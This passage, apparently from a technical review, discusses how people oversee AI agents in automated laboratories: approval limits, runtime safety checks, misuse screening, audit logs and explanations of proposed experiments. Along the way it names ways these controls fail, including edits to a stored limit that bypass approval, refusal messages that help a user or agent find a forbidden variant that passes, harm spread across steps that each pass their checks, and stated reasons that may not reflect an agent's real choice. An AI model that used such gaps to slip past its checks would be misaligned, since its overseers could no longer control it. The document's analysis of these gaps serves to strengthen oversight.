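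The longest the agent went without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, and in that time it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If each injection had needed its own approval, someone would have had to answer 13 requests or leave the instrument idle.

The campaign produced usable data from 26 wells. The agent flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures. Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant, and its largest dose, in well E4, gave about 30 per cent of the theoretical yield. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product, and a separate analysis in the instrument maker's software also ranked E4 first. The campaign tested each condition in only one well, so it doesn't show how much the yield would vary between repeats.

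### A limit changed outside the approval process

The researcher approved 20 injections, then about 20 minutes later asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record without a new approval.

The campaign used 20 injections, so the original limit would not have blocked any of them. The person who changed the limit was entitled to do so, but the change exposed a weakness in the design. The software compares each request with a stored number, so any person or program that can edit that number can raise the limit, and later requests will pass the check as normal. The stored number therefore needs protection as well as the approval card.

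A laboratory could close this gap by restricting access to the record and adding an amendment form that requires the same approval as the original limit. Restricting access without the form could make the problem worse, because researchers often have good reasons to change a plan and would look for another way around the restriction.

### Choosing wells under a fixed limit

Because the agent had been told to measure every well, it could choose only the order and the repeats. To test its choices under a tight budget, the Toronto team replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored result for each well the agent chose. They ran 23 simulated campaigns.

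| Injections allowed | Campaigns that identified the best well |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 8 or more | 14 of 14 |

The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. At 15 minutes per injection, that saves nearly two hours. The agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes per campaign at budgets of 8 to 24 injections.

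Random order is easy to beat on this plate. A fixed rule of measuring the largest dose of each oxidant first would have reached E4 within six injections, not counting repeats. The rule happens to suit these results, but it shows why researchers need to compare the agent with simple schedules and Bayesian optimisation before crediting it with saving experiments.

The injection limit also affected how the agent searched. In the one simulated campaign that allowed 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in order and did not reach E4 until injection 21. A researcher who sets a generous limit to be safe may therefore get a slower search, unless the objective explicitly prioritizes finding the best condition quickly.

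### From a written rule to a runtime check

The Toronto limits were easy to enforce because they were numbers and lists. Most laboratory safety rules are sentences in manuals, which a robot's controller cannot check directly. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate such sentences into fields that ordinary code can use. One example is a rule for hydrochloric acid: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, releases toxic chlorine gas when mixed with the acid.

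| Field | Value for this rule |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block the action |

A compiler uses the type of rule to pick a check from a library and fills in the details. Before each robot action, the software runs every check that covers it, using the containers' current contents, volume and temperature. It then allows, modifies or blocks the action. If the compiler cannot turn a translated rule into a working check, it rejects the translation. Someone has to follow up on each rejection, or the rule will remain in the manual without a check to enforce it.

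The training set contained 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements and other sources, which paraphrasing expanded to 812 examples. On rules from sources left out of training, LabGuard scored 79.4 out of 100 for identifying the actions a rule covers. But it reproduced the exact condition for only 23 per cent of the rules. Some of the mismatches were harmless differences in wording, and a check can still work without an exact match if it runs at the right moment and looks up the right substances.

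Yang and colleagues then replayed 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones.

| Source of the checks | Unsafe scenarios caught, out of 70 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 7 | 1 |
| Keyword patterns | 34 | 9 |
| LabGuard's translations | 41 | 7 |
| Correct translations by people | 54 | 4 |

LabGuard missed 29 unsafe scenarios. Correct translations would have caught 13 of them. The other 16 needed types of checks that the library lacked, such as tracking the heat from a reaction, so a better language model would not have caught them.

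The paper's main result is a fall in unsafe events in simulations from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent. The higher figure came from using a language model without special training to translate the rules, and the lower one from using the full system. Both setups included runtime checks, so the difference measures the value of better translation, not of having checks.

Another simulation used a robot that was bad at pouring. The full safety layer reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt and raised the success rate from 10 to 40 per cent. Limits on the robot's movement reduced violations to 0.9 when used alone. Yang and colleagues tested LabGuard only in simulation, so its performance with real sensors and spills is unknown.

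### Defining the permitted operating conditions

*Safe-SDL* proposes defining where the whole laboratory may operate, instead of translating rules one at a time. It borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving vehicles, where it means the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. For a laboratory, let *x* describe its current state, including temperatures, pressures, robot positions and the contents of each container. The state is permitted if

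*c*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0 for every constraint *i*

For a reactor that must stay at or below 100 °C, the constraint is *c*(*x*) = temperature − 100. Other constraints can cover incompatible chemicals, areas a robot arm must not enter, and the order of steps. People write these limits in advance, whereas the safe-exploration methods in the previous section learn their limits from measurements.

A reactor at 99 °C is within its limit but may be heating too fast to stop in time. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a control barrier function, which restricts how quickly the safety margin can shrink. If *h* is the margin, here 100 minus the temperature, the controller must satisfy

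rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γh*

With *γ* at 0.1 per minute, the reactor may heat by up to 2 °C per minute at 80 °C, but only 0.5 °C per minute at 95 °C. If the agent requests faster heating, the controller uses the closest permitted rate. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the reactor and enough cooling to enforce the rule. Once a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, the controller has no safe setting.

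*Safe-SDL* also treats each operation as a transaction. The software logs the request, locks the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the predicted path against the limits, runs the operation and confirms the result. In the paper's example, an agent submits a request to add all of a catalyst at once. The software rejects it because the simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300 °C. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst in drops over 30 minutes, which passes.

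Some hazards develop too quickly for a person or a planning program to react. One heating technique used in materials research, for instance, exceeds 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Protection then has to come from the equipment, for example by limiting the energy available. Pressure vessels have rupture discs that burst at a set pressure, even if every computer has failed.

*Safe-SDL* is a design framework that draws its examples from other groups' systems. Its strongest evidence is that language models often miss hazards in laboratory safety tests. This supports using independent safeguards but does not show how well the framework's own safeguards work. The paper proposes useful ways to measure that, including incidents per hour of operation and the share of safe operations wrongly blocked.

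### Simulation checks in AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses simulation checks with physical equipment. Its developers published their results in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, according to 江 (2026), *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, in the newspaper China Science Daily. A user describes an experiment in ordinary language, and several agents then search the literature, choose reagents, write and run the instrument code, and analyse the results.

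In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital data in DNA and recovered it exactly. The full cycle took 11,382 hardware operations over about 203.5 hours, according to *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news service NetEase Tech (网易科技). At an average of one every 64 seconds for more than eight days, there were far too many operations for a person to approve individually.

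Before sending code to the instruments, AutoDNA runs it in a simulation that tracks liquid volumes and checks instrument settings and container positions. In one case, the simulation caught code that tried to measure a sample's fluorescence before the sample was in the instrument. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the system found a missing reagent transfer by comparing its code with the instrument documentation. Without the correction, the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells. These examples show what kinds of error the checks can catch, but not how many they miss.

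AutoDNA's flexibility makes advance approval harder. If a heater is busy, the agents can move the step to another instrument and rewrite the code. The checks therefore have to run on the final code, and a person who approved the original procedure has not necessarily approved the new one.

The agents can also widen the search themselves. While improving a method for making DNA, they decided to add a surfactant and raise the concentrations of several reagents. Wu and colleagues present this freedom as an advantage over systems with a fixed search space, and it may well lead to better methods. But unlike the Toronto researcher, who could see all 28 wells before approving the campaign, someone approving an AutoDNA campaign cannot see every change the agents might make. A list of permitted reagents and maximum concentrations would restore some control while still letting the agents change the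 procedure.

### Operational safety and misuse

The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, quotes his comment to *Nature*'s news team: "It's really important to have the human in the loop." Lucks objected that a user can set up an operation and then lose track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause running experiments.

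Chen's reply concedes much of the criticism, since it describes safeguards the laboratory would need rather than results from testing them. Turner points out that people took part in the demonstrations by building and configuring the laboratory, preparing reagents, dealing with a few equipment failures and interpreting some results. During the DNA storage run, they mainly cleared waste and restocked supplies when the system prompted them, which doesn't in itself give people any say over what the agents do with those supplies.

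Human authorisation can also serve two purposes. One is operational safety, which means that an experiment runs as intended without injuring anyone or damaging equipment. The other is preventing misuse, which means refusing work that would be dangerous even if it ran perfectly. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, made this distinction in a commentary published with the AutoDNA paper, where he also called for screening experiments before they run.

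A simulation cannot screen for misuse, because a harmful experiment with correct volumes and instrument settings would pass. The simulation would even make such an experiment more likely to work by catching mistakes. Screening for misuse has to consider what the experiment would produce, what it is for and who requested it. Turner also recommends access controls and records of who authorised the work.

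The simplest screen compares requests with a list. *Safe-SDL* describes how ChemCrow, a language-model agent for chemistry, checks requested compounds against lists of controlled chemicals before it plans a synthesis. Reviewers can easily inspect a list, but it covers only known concerns. Other cases require judgement about the purpose of the work, possibly from a specialist.

Screening also hinders legitimate researchers. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a screen catches 90 per cent of harmful requests but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 requests, it would flag about 100 harmless ones and, most likely, the harmful one. Refusing every flagged request would obstruct a lot of ordinary research, so most flagged requests should go to a reviewer with the relevant expertise.

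The AutoDNA demonstrations used nucleic acids, not cells or animals, and Turner notes that they do not show that a novice could carry out dangerous biological work. The case for screening is that such laboratories reduce the practical skill users need, and that safeguards are easier to add before access is widespread. Turner argues that evaluations should test what people can do with the complete system, including whether the screen correctly identifies prohibited work. A language model's refusal to answer a harmful question in a chat is not evidence of either.

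### When every step is permitted

Harm can also come from a series of steps that each pass their checks. Suppose a rule allows a robot to add up to 10 millilitres at a time to a 50-millilitre flask. Six 10-millilitre additions would overfill the flask, but a program that checks only the size of each addition would allow them all. A program that tracks the total volume would block the sixth. LabGuard's checks therefore use the current state of each container, and some also cover the order of steps.

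State tracking works only for what the software records. If one campaign sends acid to a shared waste bottle and another sends bleach, each step can look safe unless the software tracks the bottle's contents across both campaigns. AutoDNA runs experiments for several users at once, so a laboratory like this needs one record for the whole facility rather than one for each request.

The record can also be wrong. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that made an unexpected by-product along with the intended compound. The two had the same mass, so the mass spectrometer did not distinguish them, and the system continued with the next reactions. The synthesis failed and no one was hurt, but any safety check on those later steps would have assumed the wrong ingredients. A second type of measurement, such as nuclear magnetic resonance, could have revealed the difference.

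A permitted step can also commit the laboratory to a process it cannot safely finish. If a reaction needs three hours of cooling and the coolant will last for two, the reaction should not start, even though its first minute would be within every temperature limit. *Safe-SDL* addresses this with a "safety envelope", the set of states from which the available controls can keep the laboratory within its limits. The envelope would exclude this reaction only if the model of the laboratory included the coolant supply.

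Misuse is harder to detect when it is spread across a series of requests, because no single request may reveal the purpose of the work. A screen would have to assess related requests together, and possibly compare projects or laboratories, which would mean sharing information that researchers often have good reason to keep confidential. Approving a whole campaign helps because the reviewer sees both the objective and the planned experiments, but the reviewer still can't see a connection to work done elsewhere.

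### Audit records

Reviewers need a reliable record to check a series of steps or investigate an accident. The Toronto system stores each tool call with its inputs and result, and the agent cannot delete or change its records. The system also links each action to the agent and the user's account. A reviewer can see which well the agent chose, what data it had at the time and which checks it passed.

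The record does not cover everything that affected the experiment. People prepared the plate by hand, and researchers could operate the instrument directly through its manufacturer's software. After the campaign's last injection, a request to remeasure one failed well was refused because the instrument was being operated directly. The team had already exported the campaign's log, so this refusal is not among the 12. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* lists a single log of sample preparation, instrument use, agent choices and human interventions as future work. Such a log should also record every change to a limit, including the old and new values and who made the change.

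*Safe-SDL* proposes signing log entries cryptographically and storing them so that nobody can alter them. A signature can show that an entry has not changed, but not that it was correct when it was written. A signed log would still have recorded the by-product in the automated synthesis as the intended compound.

The log should also include refused requests. The Toronto agent's instructions tell it to use a refusal to correct its request, and the error messages explain what went wrong. This helps an agent fix honest mistakes, but the same messages could help an agent or a user find a version of a forbidden request that passes. A reviewer could spot a run of similar refusals followed by an approval only if the refusals are logged.

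## Explaining a proposed experiment to its overseer

A log lets people review an experiment after it has run, but an overseer has to understand the experiment before approving it. The overseer needs to know exactly what the equipment will do and why the agent chose this experiment over the others.

### What an instruction permits

Suppose an agent in the quantum-dot laboratory proposes to "test whether light drives the reaction". The equipment could run a single droplet with the lamp off, or 30 droplets at ten light intensities. An overseer who approves this proposal approves only its aim. The program or technician who turns it into a protocol will determine how much the laboratory spends and learns.

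Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Informative Actions*, measured this effect with two language models, DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-27B. They generated 30 simulated research problems. In each, a neural network with six candidate components does better on some data sets, and the agent has to plan an experiment to find out why. The experiment tests the effect of removing one or more components and repeats each training run 2 to 12 times, which makes 693 possible designs. Each design uses 1 + 0.6 × (components tested) + 0.35 × (repeats) units of a budget of 4, 6 or 8 units.

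The agents gave their instructions in four formats. A fixed program, the executor, filled in whatever an instruction left out. Each instruction's score is the information gained per unit of cost, as a percentage of that achieved by the best design within budget. If an instruction permits several designs, its score is their average, with zero for any design that exceeds the budget.

| What the agent must state | Designs permitted | DeepSeek | Qwen3.8-27B |
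|---|---|---|---|
| The name of an action, and a reason | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| The component to investigate, and a reason | 2 | 25% | 25% |
| A complete design: target, components to test, repeats and success criterion | 1 | 76% | 57% |
| A complete design and a prediction | 1 | 75% | 54% |

Arxidin and colleagues also calculate an ambiguity index, which is 1 − 1/(number of designs permitted). It is 0.75 for an action name, 0.5 for a named component and 0 for a complete design.

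The 13 per cent baseline is low partly because the executor, when given an action name, considered only designs with two or four repeats. Choosing at random from all the designs within budget would have scored 44 per cent, closing half of the gap for DeepSeek and 70 per cent of it for Qwen. The size of the improvement therefore depends as much on the executor as on the agents.

Overseers have reason not to approve vague instructions, because these leave important choices to the executor. When an agent named only the component to investigate, the same approved instruction led to a score of about 14 per cent if the executor favoured designs that used less of the budget, and about 36 per cent if it favoured designs that used more. The executor could also exceed the budget. One of the four designs permitted by an action name uses 4.1 units, which is too much for a budget of 4.

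When the researchers asked for an action name and a detailed reason that discussed components and repeats, the score stayed at 13 per cent because the software passed only the action name to the executor. A complete design on a single line scored at least 75 per cent. An overseer should therefore base approval on the fields that control the equipment, not on the accompanying explanation.

A complete design can still be a bad one, as testing all six components with five repeats, whatever the problem, scored 15 per cent. People may be able to tell better designs from worse ones. In a separate test, 18 people with research experience compared proposals in pairs, and their rankings agreed fairly well with the calculated information per unit of cost (an average correlation of 0.73). But twelve of them finished 48 comparisons and 12 attention checks in under ten minutes, so most of these judgements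 were quick impressions.

The score also does not depend on the agent's reasons. Two identical designs get the same score even if the agent justifies one with a sound argument and the other with nonsense, so the study does not show whether an agent can explain its choice.

### Calculating reasons from the score

When a program ranks experiments with an acquisition function, software can calculate an explanation from the same numbers. It can use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total fairly among the players who produced it. *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) applies them to optimisation in a method called ShapleyBO. The players are the experiment's settings, and the total is the difference between the proposal's score and the average score.

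The quantum-dot recipe with a predicted brightness of 75 ± 10 has an upper confidence bound of 75 + 2 × 10 = 95 when *β* is 2. Suppose the average recipe scores 60, and only the light intensity and the reaction time vary. Fixing the light intensity at its proposed value raises the average score to 75, fixing the reaction time does the same, and fixing both gives 95. The light intensity therefore adds 15 points if the software fixes it first and 20 if it fixes it second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 17.5, and the reaction time has the same Shapley value.

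The score is a sum of two parts, so the software can split each Shapley value into the same two parts. Suppose the average score of 60 consists of 50 for predicted brightness and 10 for uncertainty. Fixing the light intensity changes these to 65 and 10, and fixing the reaction time changes them to 55 and 20.

| Setting | From predicted brightness | From uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light intensity | 17.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
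| Reaction time | 7.5 | 10 | 17.5 |

The program proposes this light intensity because its model predicts bright dots there, and this reaction time mostly because it has little data there. A chemist who already knows what happens at that reaction time can see that the experiment is less useful than it looks.

Rodemann and colleagues tested ShapleyBO in a simulation using data from 15 people who had worn a soft exosuit that assists the back during lifting. In the simulation, a partner could overrule the optimiser's choice of how strongly the suit should assist. A partner who used Shapley values to decide when to intervene got better results for all 15 people than the optimiser alone or partners who used other rules. The advantage was statistically significant for ten of the 15.

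However, the partner receiving these explanations was a second optimiser, not a person. It started with 90 data points, while the first optimiser started with three. When the researchers gave the partner far less prior knowledge, every team did worse than the first optimiser working alone, so an explanation helps only when the partner has knowledge that the optimiser lacks.

Other methods summarise what the surrogate model has learned about the whole search space. Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2025), in *Explainable Bayesian Optimization*, present TNTRules, which is short for "tune-no-tune rules". It works as follows:

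1. The software draws settings at random from the whole search space and asks the surrogate for a prediction and an uncertainty at each.
2. It groups similar settings, but only merges groups whose predictions vary little.
3. It writes a rule for each group: if the settings are within these ranges, the outcome should be within that range.
4. It ranks the rules, giving half of the weight to how likely a region is to contain a good solution, and discards the rest.

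The user also gets a list of which settings to adjust and which to leave alone. For one neural network, the advice was to leave the number of neurons unchanged and try training for 19 to 49 passes through the data.

On six problems of this kind, TNTRules produced between 3 and 23 rules. Between 81 and 100 per cent of the surrogate's predictions fell within the rules' ranges, which shows that the rules describe the surrogate well. But if the surrogate mispredicts laboratory results, the rules will be wrong too. TNTRules is also meant for people who use the results of a finished search, so it does not explain why the program proposes a particular experiment next.

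### Showing the runner-up

People who ask why an agent chose an experiment often want to know why it did not choose a different one. *Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2023) describes CoExBO, a system that shows the user two candidate experiments side by side. It gives the Shapley values for each candidate's score, predicted result and uncertainty, and maps the surrogate's predictions over the two most important settings. The user picks one candidate, and after the experiment the system estimates the probability that the choice was correct.

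Four battery researchers used CoExBO to look for electrolytes, the liquids that carry ions through a battery, with the highest conductivity. When shown explanations, they picked the better candidate more often and the search went faster. Four people are too few to show how well this would work for others, and their habits differed. One initially relied heavily on the optimiser's suggestions, while another kept trusting their own preferences even as the surrogate model improved. Adachi and colleagues noticed that participants tended to treat the surrogate model and the explanations as an oracle that understood the whole scientific process.

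The runner-up experiment has to differ enough from the best one to be worth comparing. If the best experiment is at 80 °C, the second-highest score may belong to the same experiment at 80.1 °C, and a reviewer would learn nothing from comparing the two. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) presents a method that balances usefulness against variety and has experts choose among discrete options.

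If the experiment is meant to distinguish between hypotheses, the explanation can also include what each hypothesis predicts and what each result would change. Suppose the agent proposes test A from the earlier example, and the campaign ends when either hypothesis reaches 95 per cent. The runner-up is the test that is right 80 per cent of the time.

| | Test A (proposed) | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
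| Expected information gain | 0.36 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Chance of a positive result if *h*1 is true | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of a positive result if *h*2 is true | 10% | 20% |
| Probability of *h*1 after a positive result | 97% | 94% |
| Probability of *h*1 after a negative result | 31% | 50% |

The written part could be short:

> I propose running test A once. A positive result would end the campaign in favour of *h*1. A negative result would make *h*2 the more likely hypothesis, and the next step would be to repeat the test. With the runner-up, a positive result would fall just short of the 95 per cent needed to end the campaign, and a negative result would leave the two hypotheses equally likely. Test C would give more information, but its 5 per cent chance of a toxic release exceeds the 1 per cent limit. This ranking assumes that test A is right 90 per cent of the time. If the true figure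 is below 80 per cent, the runner-up is better.

The last two sentences may be the most useful to a reviewer. In the earlier example, a degraded reagent had cut test A's accuracy to 60 per cent. A technician who knew the reagent's age could have caught the mistake from this account, because it includes the assumption and how wrong that assumption would have to be to change the choice.

An agent that calculates expected information gain already has nearly all of these numbers, so producing the account takes little extra work. For an agent that chooses directly, someone would have to obtain the probabilities separately. In both cases, the account needs the complete protocol attached. Without it, the reviewer could approve an experiment because the reason for it is good, without knowing exactly what the agent will do.

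### The egg-cooking study

The largest test of such explanations with people, *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), recruited 213 participants online to operate a simulated egg-cooking machine. It had six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. An optimiser recommended values, some deliberately slightly off, and participants adjusted them to get a perfect soft-boiled egg. They had five tries per egg, and after each one they learned whether the egg was undercooked, overcooked or perfect.

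All participants first cooked three eggs with only the recommended values. They then cooked three more with an explanation from TNTRules, which listed the settings to adjust and a range for each. A third of them saw the explanation as a bar chart, a third as a rule and a third as a sentence.

With an explanation, 344 of 639 eggs were perfect (54 per cent), compared with 185 of 639 (29 per cent) without one. Participants given an explanation also needed fewer tries, found the task less mentally demanding and trusted the system more. The format of the explanation made no significant difference to any of these results, which makes sense because all three formats gave largely the same advice. This suggests that developers should worry more about what an explanation contains than how it looks.

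Some of the improvement may come from practice, because the eggs without explanations always came first. The researchers varied the eggs so that nobody could reuse an earlier answer, but participants could still get better at using the machine and interpreting its feedback. Giving half of the participants the explanations first would have separated the two effects.

This study measured how well people use good advice. The explanations were truthful by design and narrowed down where the answer was, so following them was nearly always right. An overseer also has to recognise bad advice, usually without being able to try the experiment first, so the study doesn't show that explanations help people catch bad experiments.

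The researchers looked for over-reliance and found no evidence of it. In 44 per cent of the successful cases, participants had tried values outside the recommended ranges. But over-reliance means following wrong advice, and the system gave little of it. The rise in trust is equally hard to interpret. It is good if the system deserves more trust, but would be harmful if the next proposal were faulty.

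A test of oversight would mix faulty proposals with sound ones, give each a plausible explanation, and count how many of each kind reviewers reject. Both counts are necessary. If five proposals in 100 are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95 per cent of the time without catching any of the faulty ones.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually determined the choice. Explanations calculated from the acquisition function are more likely to be faithful, because the agent used the same function to pick the experiment. A reviewer can also check them by rerunning the ranking.

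Even so, a calculated explanation may be approximate. To save computation, Adachi and colleagues calculate CoExBO's Shapley values from an upper bound on the average score rather than the average. An explanation can also be faithful to a model that is wrong. If the agent chose test A because, in its model, the test is right 90 per cent of the time, an explanation based on that figure is faithful even if the true figure is only 60 per cent.

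A language model that chooses an experiment directly can also write a paragraph explaining why. The paragraph may be accurate, but nothing guarantees that the reasons it gives led to the choice, and it may omit the factors that did.

A reviewer can test an agent's written reason by changing the fact it relies on. If an agent says it prefers test A because A is the most accurate, the reviewer can run the agent again with a record that puts A's accuracy at 60 per cent. If the agent still picks A and gives the same reason, accuracy probably did not decide its choice. If it switches, the result supports the explanation but does not prove it, because accuracy may have been one of several influences. The agent's choices can also vary from run to run, so the reviewer needs to repeat the comparison.

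Language models can still help present reasons that other software has calculated. In the egg study, TNTRules produced rules with settings and ranges that came from the surrogate, and GPT-4 wrote those rules as sentences. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, but ordinary code could do most of that check by comparing each number in the text with the number in the rule.

### Choosing experiments that people can follow

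Another option is to make the experiments simpler. Optimisers often change settings that hardly matter, and may push them to the edge of the permitted range. A reviewer then has to assess every change without knowing which ones are important.

*BONSAI* (Daulton, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for removing unnecessary changes from a proposed experiment. It starts with the highest-scoring proposal and a default recipe that people already know. It resets the proposal's settings to their default values one at a time, always choosing the reset that lowers the score least, and stops when any further reset would lower the score too much. In the main tests, the limit was 20 per cent of the proposal's advantage over the highest-scoring experiment already tried.

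Suppose a proposal changes four settings and has an expected improvement of 2.0, while repeating any earlier experiment would score about zero. The limit is then 1.6. Resetting the crystal concentration lowers the score to 1.95, and resetting the reaction time as well lowers it to 1.75. Resetting either of the other two settings would take it below 1.6, so the program stops. The reviewer has two changes to assess instead of four, and knows that both are needed to keep the score from falling below the limit.

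In one test, BONSAI designed an optical display with 146 settings and found excellent designs that changed fewer than 60 settings on average. It was also run 20 times on each of four realistic problems. Every run on three of the problems, and 16 runs on the fourth, reached at least 80 per cent of the best average improvement over the default. Generating a proposal took about 1.5 times as long as with a standard optimiser, while earlier methods for finding simple recipes took at least seven times as long.

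Daulton and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the simplification can reduce performance over a campaign. The possible loss grows with the sum of the tolerances, so the search is guaranteed to approach the best result only if the tolerance shrinks as the campaign goes on. The guarantee does not cover the main tests, which kept the tolerance at 20 per cent and used a different acquisition function from the one in the proof.

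Counting changes is also a crude measure of how easy an experiment is to understand. The count depends on the default recipe, and one unfamiliar reagent may be harder to assess than ten small adjustments in temperature. The tests counted changed settings and did not measure whether reviewers found more mistakes.

A stricter approach is to exclude experiments that people cannot interpret. Adachi and colleagues attribute this method to Li and Adams (2020), and object that it may restrict the search too much and does not guarantee finding the best setting. In the egg study's review of earlier work, Chakraborty and colleagues give settings close to or between those already tested as examples of experiments that seem reasonable to people. A laboratory that allowed only these would never test a setting far outside the range it had already tested.

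If nobody on a laboratory's staff understands how test A works, the laboratory can use the 80 per cent test instead, but it will need more runs to learn as much. One run of the 80 per cent test gives 0.18 bits, two independent runs give 0.32 and three give 0.41, so it takes three runs to match the 0.36 bits from a single run of A. The two extra runs may be worthwhile if they take little time and money and a reviewer can then spot a faulty result. They would not be worthwhile if each run took a week, or if an expert could explain test A to the staff in an afternoon.

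## How people redirect the search

An overseer who understands a proposed experiment may still want a different one. The simplest response is to reject the proposal, but an agent whose model and objective haven't changed may then propose nearly the same experiment. To redirect later choices too, a person has to change something the agent uses to rank experiments.

### Where a person can intervene

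The table lists six things a person can change. The examples use tests and settings from earlier sections, except in the second row.

| What the person changes | Effect on the ranking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The hypotheses considered | Tests that separate a new hypothesis from the old ones move up | Test B gives 0 bits because *h*1 and *h*2 both predict a positive half of the time. A third hypothesis with a probability of 20 per cent, under which B is always positive, raises this to 0.17 bits |
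| The prior | The order can reverse | One test is positive half of the time under *h*1 and never under *h*2. Another does the opposite. With *h*1 at 80 per cent they give 0.17 and 0.27 bits, and with *h*1 at 20 per cent the figures swap |
| The quantity to be learned | Tests with little bearing on it move down | A program learning about its whole model measures at 200 °C. One learning the yield at 60 °C measures at 65 °C |
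| The weights on cost and risk | Expensive or risky tests move down | Raising *κ* above about 5.9 puts test A ahead of test C |
| The search region | Candidates leave or join the list | Forbidding test C leaves test A in first place |
| The experiment itself | The person overrides the ranking once | The laboratory runs the 80 per cent test although A ranks first |

An override lasts for one experiment and affects later choices only through that experiment's result. The other changes stay in force until someone reverses them or the software weakens their effect. Changing the hypotheses or their prior also affects what the agent concludes from its data, so a mistake there can distort both its choice of experiments and its conclusions.

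Weights can be the hardest of these to set, because few people can say how much yield they would give up for a given gain in purity. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) describes a method in which the decision-maker compares pairs of plausible outcomes between rounds of experiments, and the software infers such trade-offs from their choices.

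### A prior that fades

Chemists often have a good idea of where the best conditions lie. They could narrow the search region to match, but the program would then never find a better recipe outside it. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, propose a softer method that multiplies the acquisition function by the person's belief:

new score = acquisition function × *π*(*x*)^(*β*/*n*)

Here *π*(*x*) is how likely the person thinks the best conditions are to be at *x*, *n* is the number of the current experiment, and *β* measures the person's confidence. As *n* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero. Any positive number raised to the power zero is 1, so the belief gradually stops affecting the score.

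Suppose a chemist thinks recipe P is four times as likely as recipe Q to be the best, but the acquisition function gives P a score of 1 and Q a score of 2. Hvarfner and colleagues set *β* to a tenth of the budget in their tests, so *β* is 5 for this campaign of 50 experiments.

| Experiment | Factor by which the belief favours P | P's new score divided by Q's | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | P |
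| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Tie |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.7 | Q |
| 50 | 1.1 | 0.6 | Q |

In a real campaign, the original scores would also change. If the laboratory tried P and got a poor result, P's score would drop and the program would move on sooner.

Hvarfner and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm for expected improvement. Given the same data, the belief can multiply the worst-case loss (the expected gap between the best result found and the best available) by at most

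(highest *π* / lowest *π*)^(*β*/*n*)

If the chemist rates the most promising conditions 100 times as likely as the least promising, this factor is 10 at the tenth experiment and 1.6 at the fiftieth. The guarantee is therefore weak early on, when the chemist's beliefs have the most influence.

In simulations on three problems, the researchers tested the method with accurate beliefs, vaguer ones, and deliberately wrong ones centred on the worst region. With good beliefs, the method stayed up to ten times closer to the best result than a standard optimiser that started from the same favoured point. With wrong beliefs, it recovered to about the standard optimiser's level within 100 experiments. In a test on training an image classifier, it did better after four experiments than standard optimisation did after 50. The belief in that test came from published default settings that had already been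 tuned, so the gain shows how much good prior knowledge helps when it is available.

The method is useful for oversight because a chemist's belief changes which recipes the laboratory tests but never enters the surrogate model. Favoring recipe P therefore can't make P's results look better than they were.

Hvarfner and colleagues note that favoring experiments people expect to perform well fits poorly with entropy-based scores, because an experiment can be informative without being expected to perform well. A laboratory that ranks experiments by expected information gain (EIG) would do better to change the hypotheses, their probabilities or what it is trying to learn.

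A belief whose influence fades as experiments accumulate also cannot replace a prohibition. Suppose a chemist warns against a solvent by rating recipes that contain it as a thousand times less likely to be best. By the fiftieth experiment, with *β* at 5, the warning only halves those recipes' scores. A dangerous solvent belongs on a list of forbidden reagents.

### Learning from comparisons

Drawing a probability distribution over six settings is hard even for an expert. Comparing two recipes is much easier, and software can infer the expert's beliefs from a series of such comparisons. Huang, Filstroff and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge*, assume that each recipe has a hidden value *g* in the expert's mind and that

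probability of preferring *x* to *x*′ = 1 / (1 + exp[*g*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*)])

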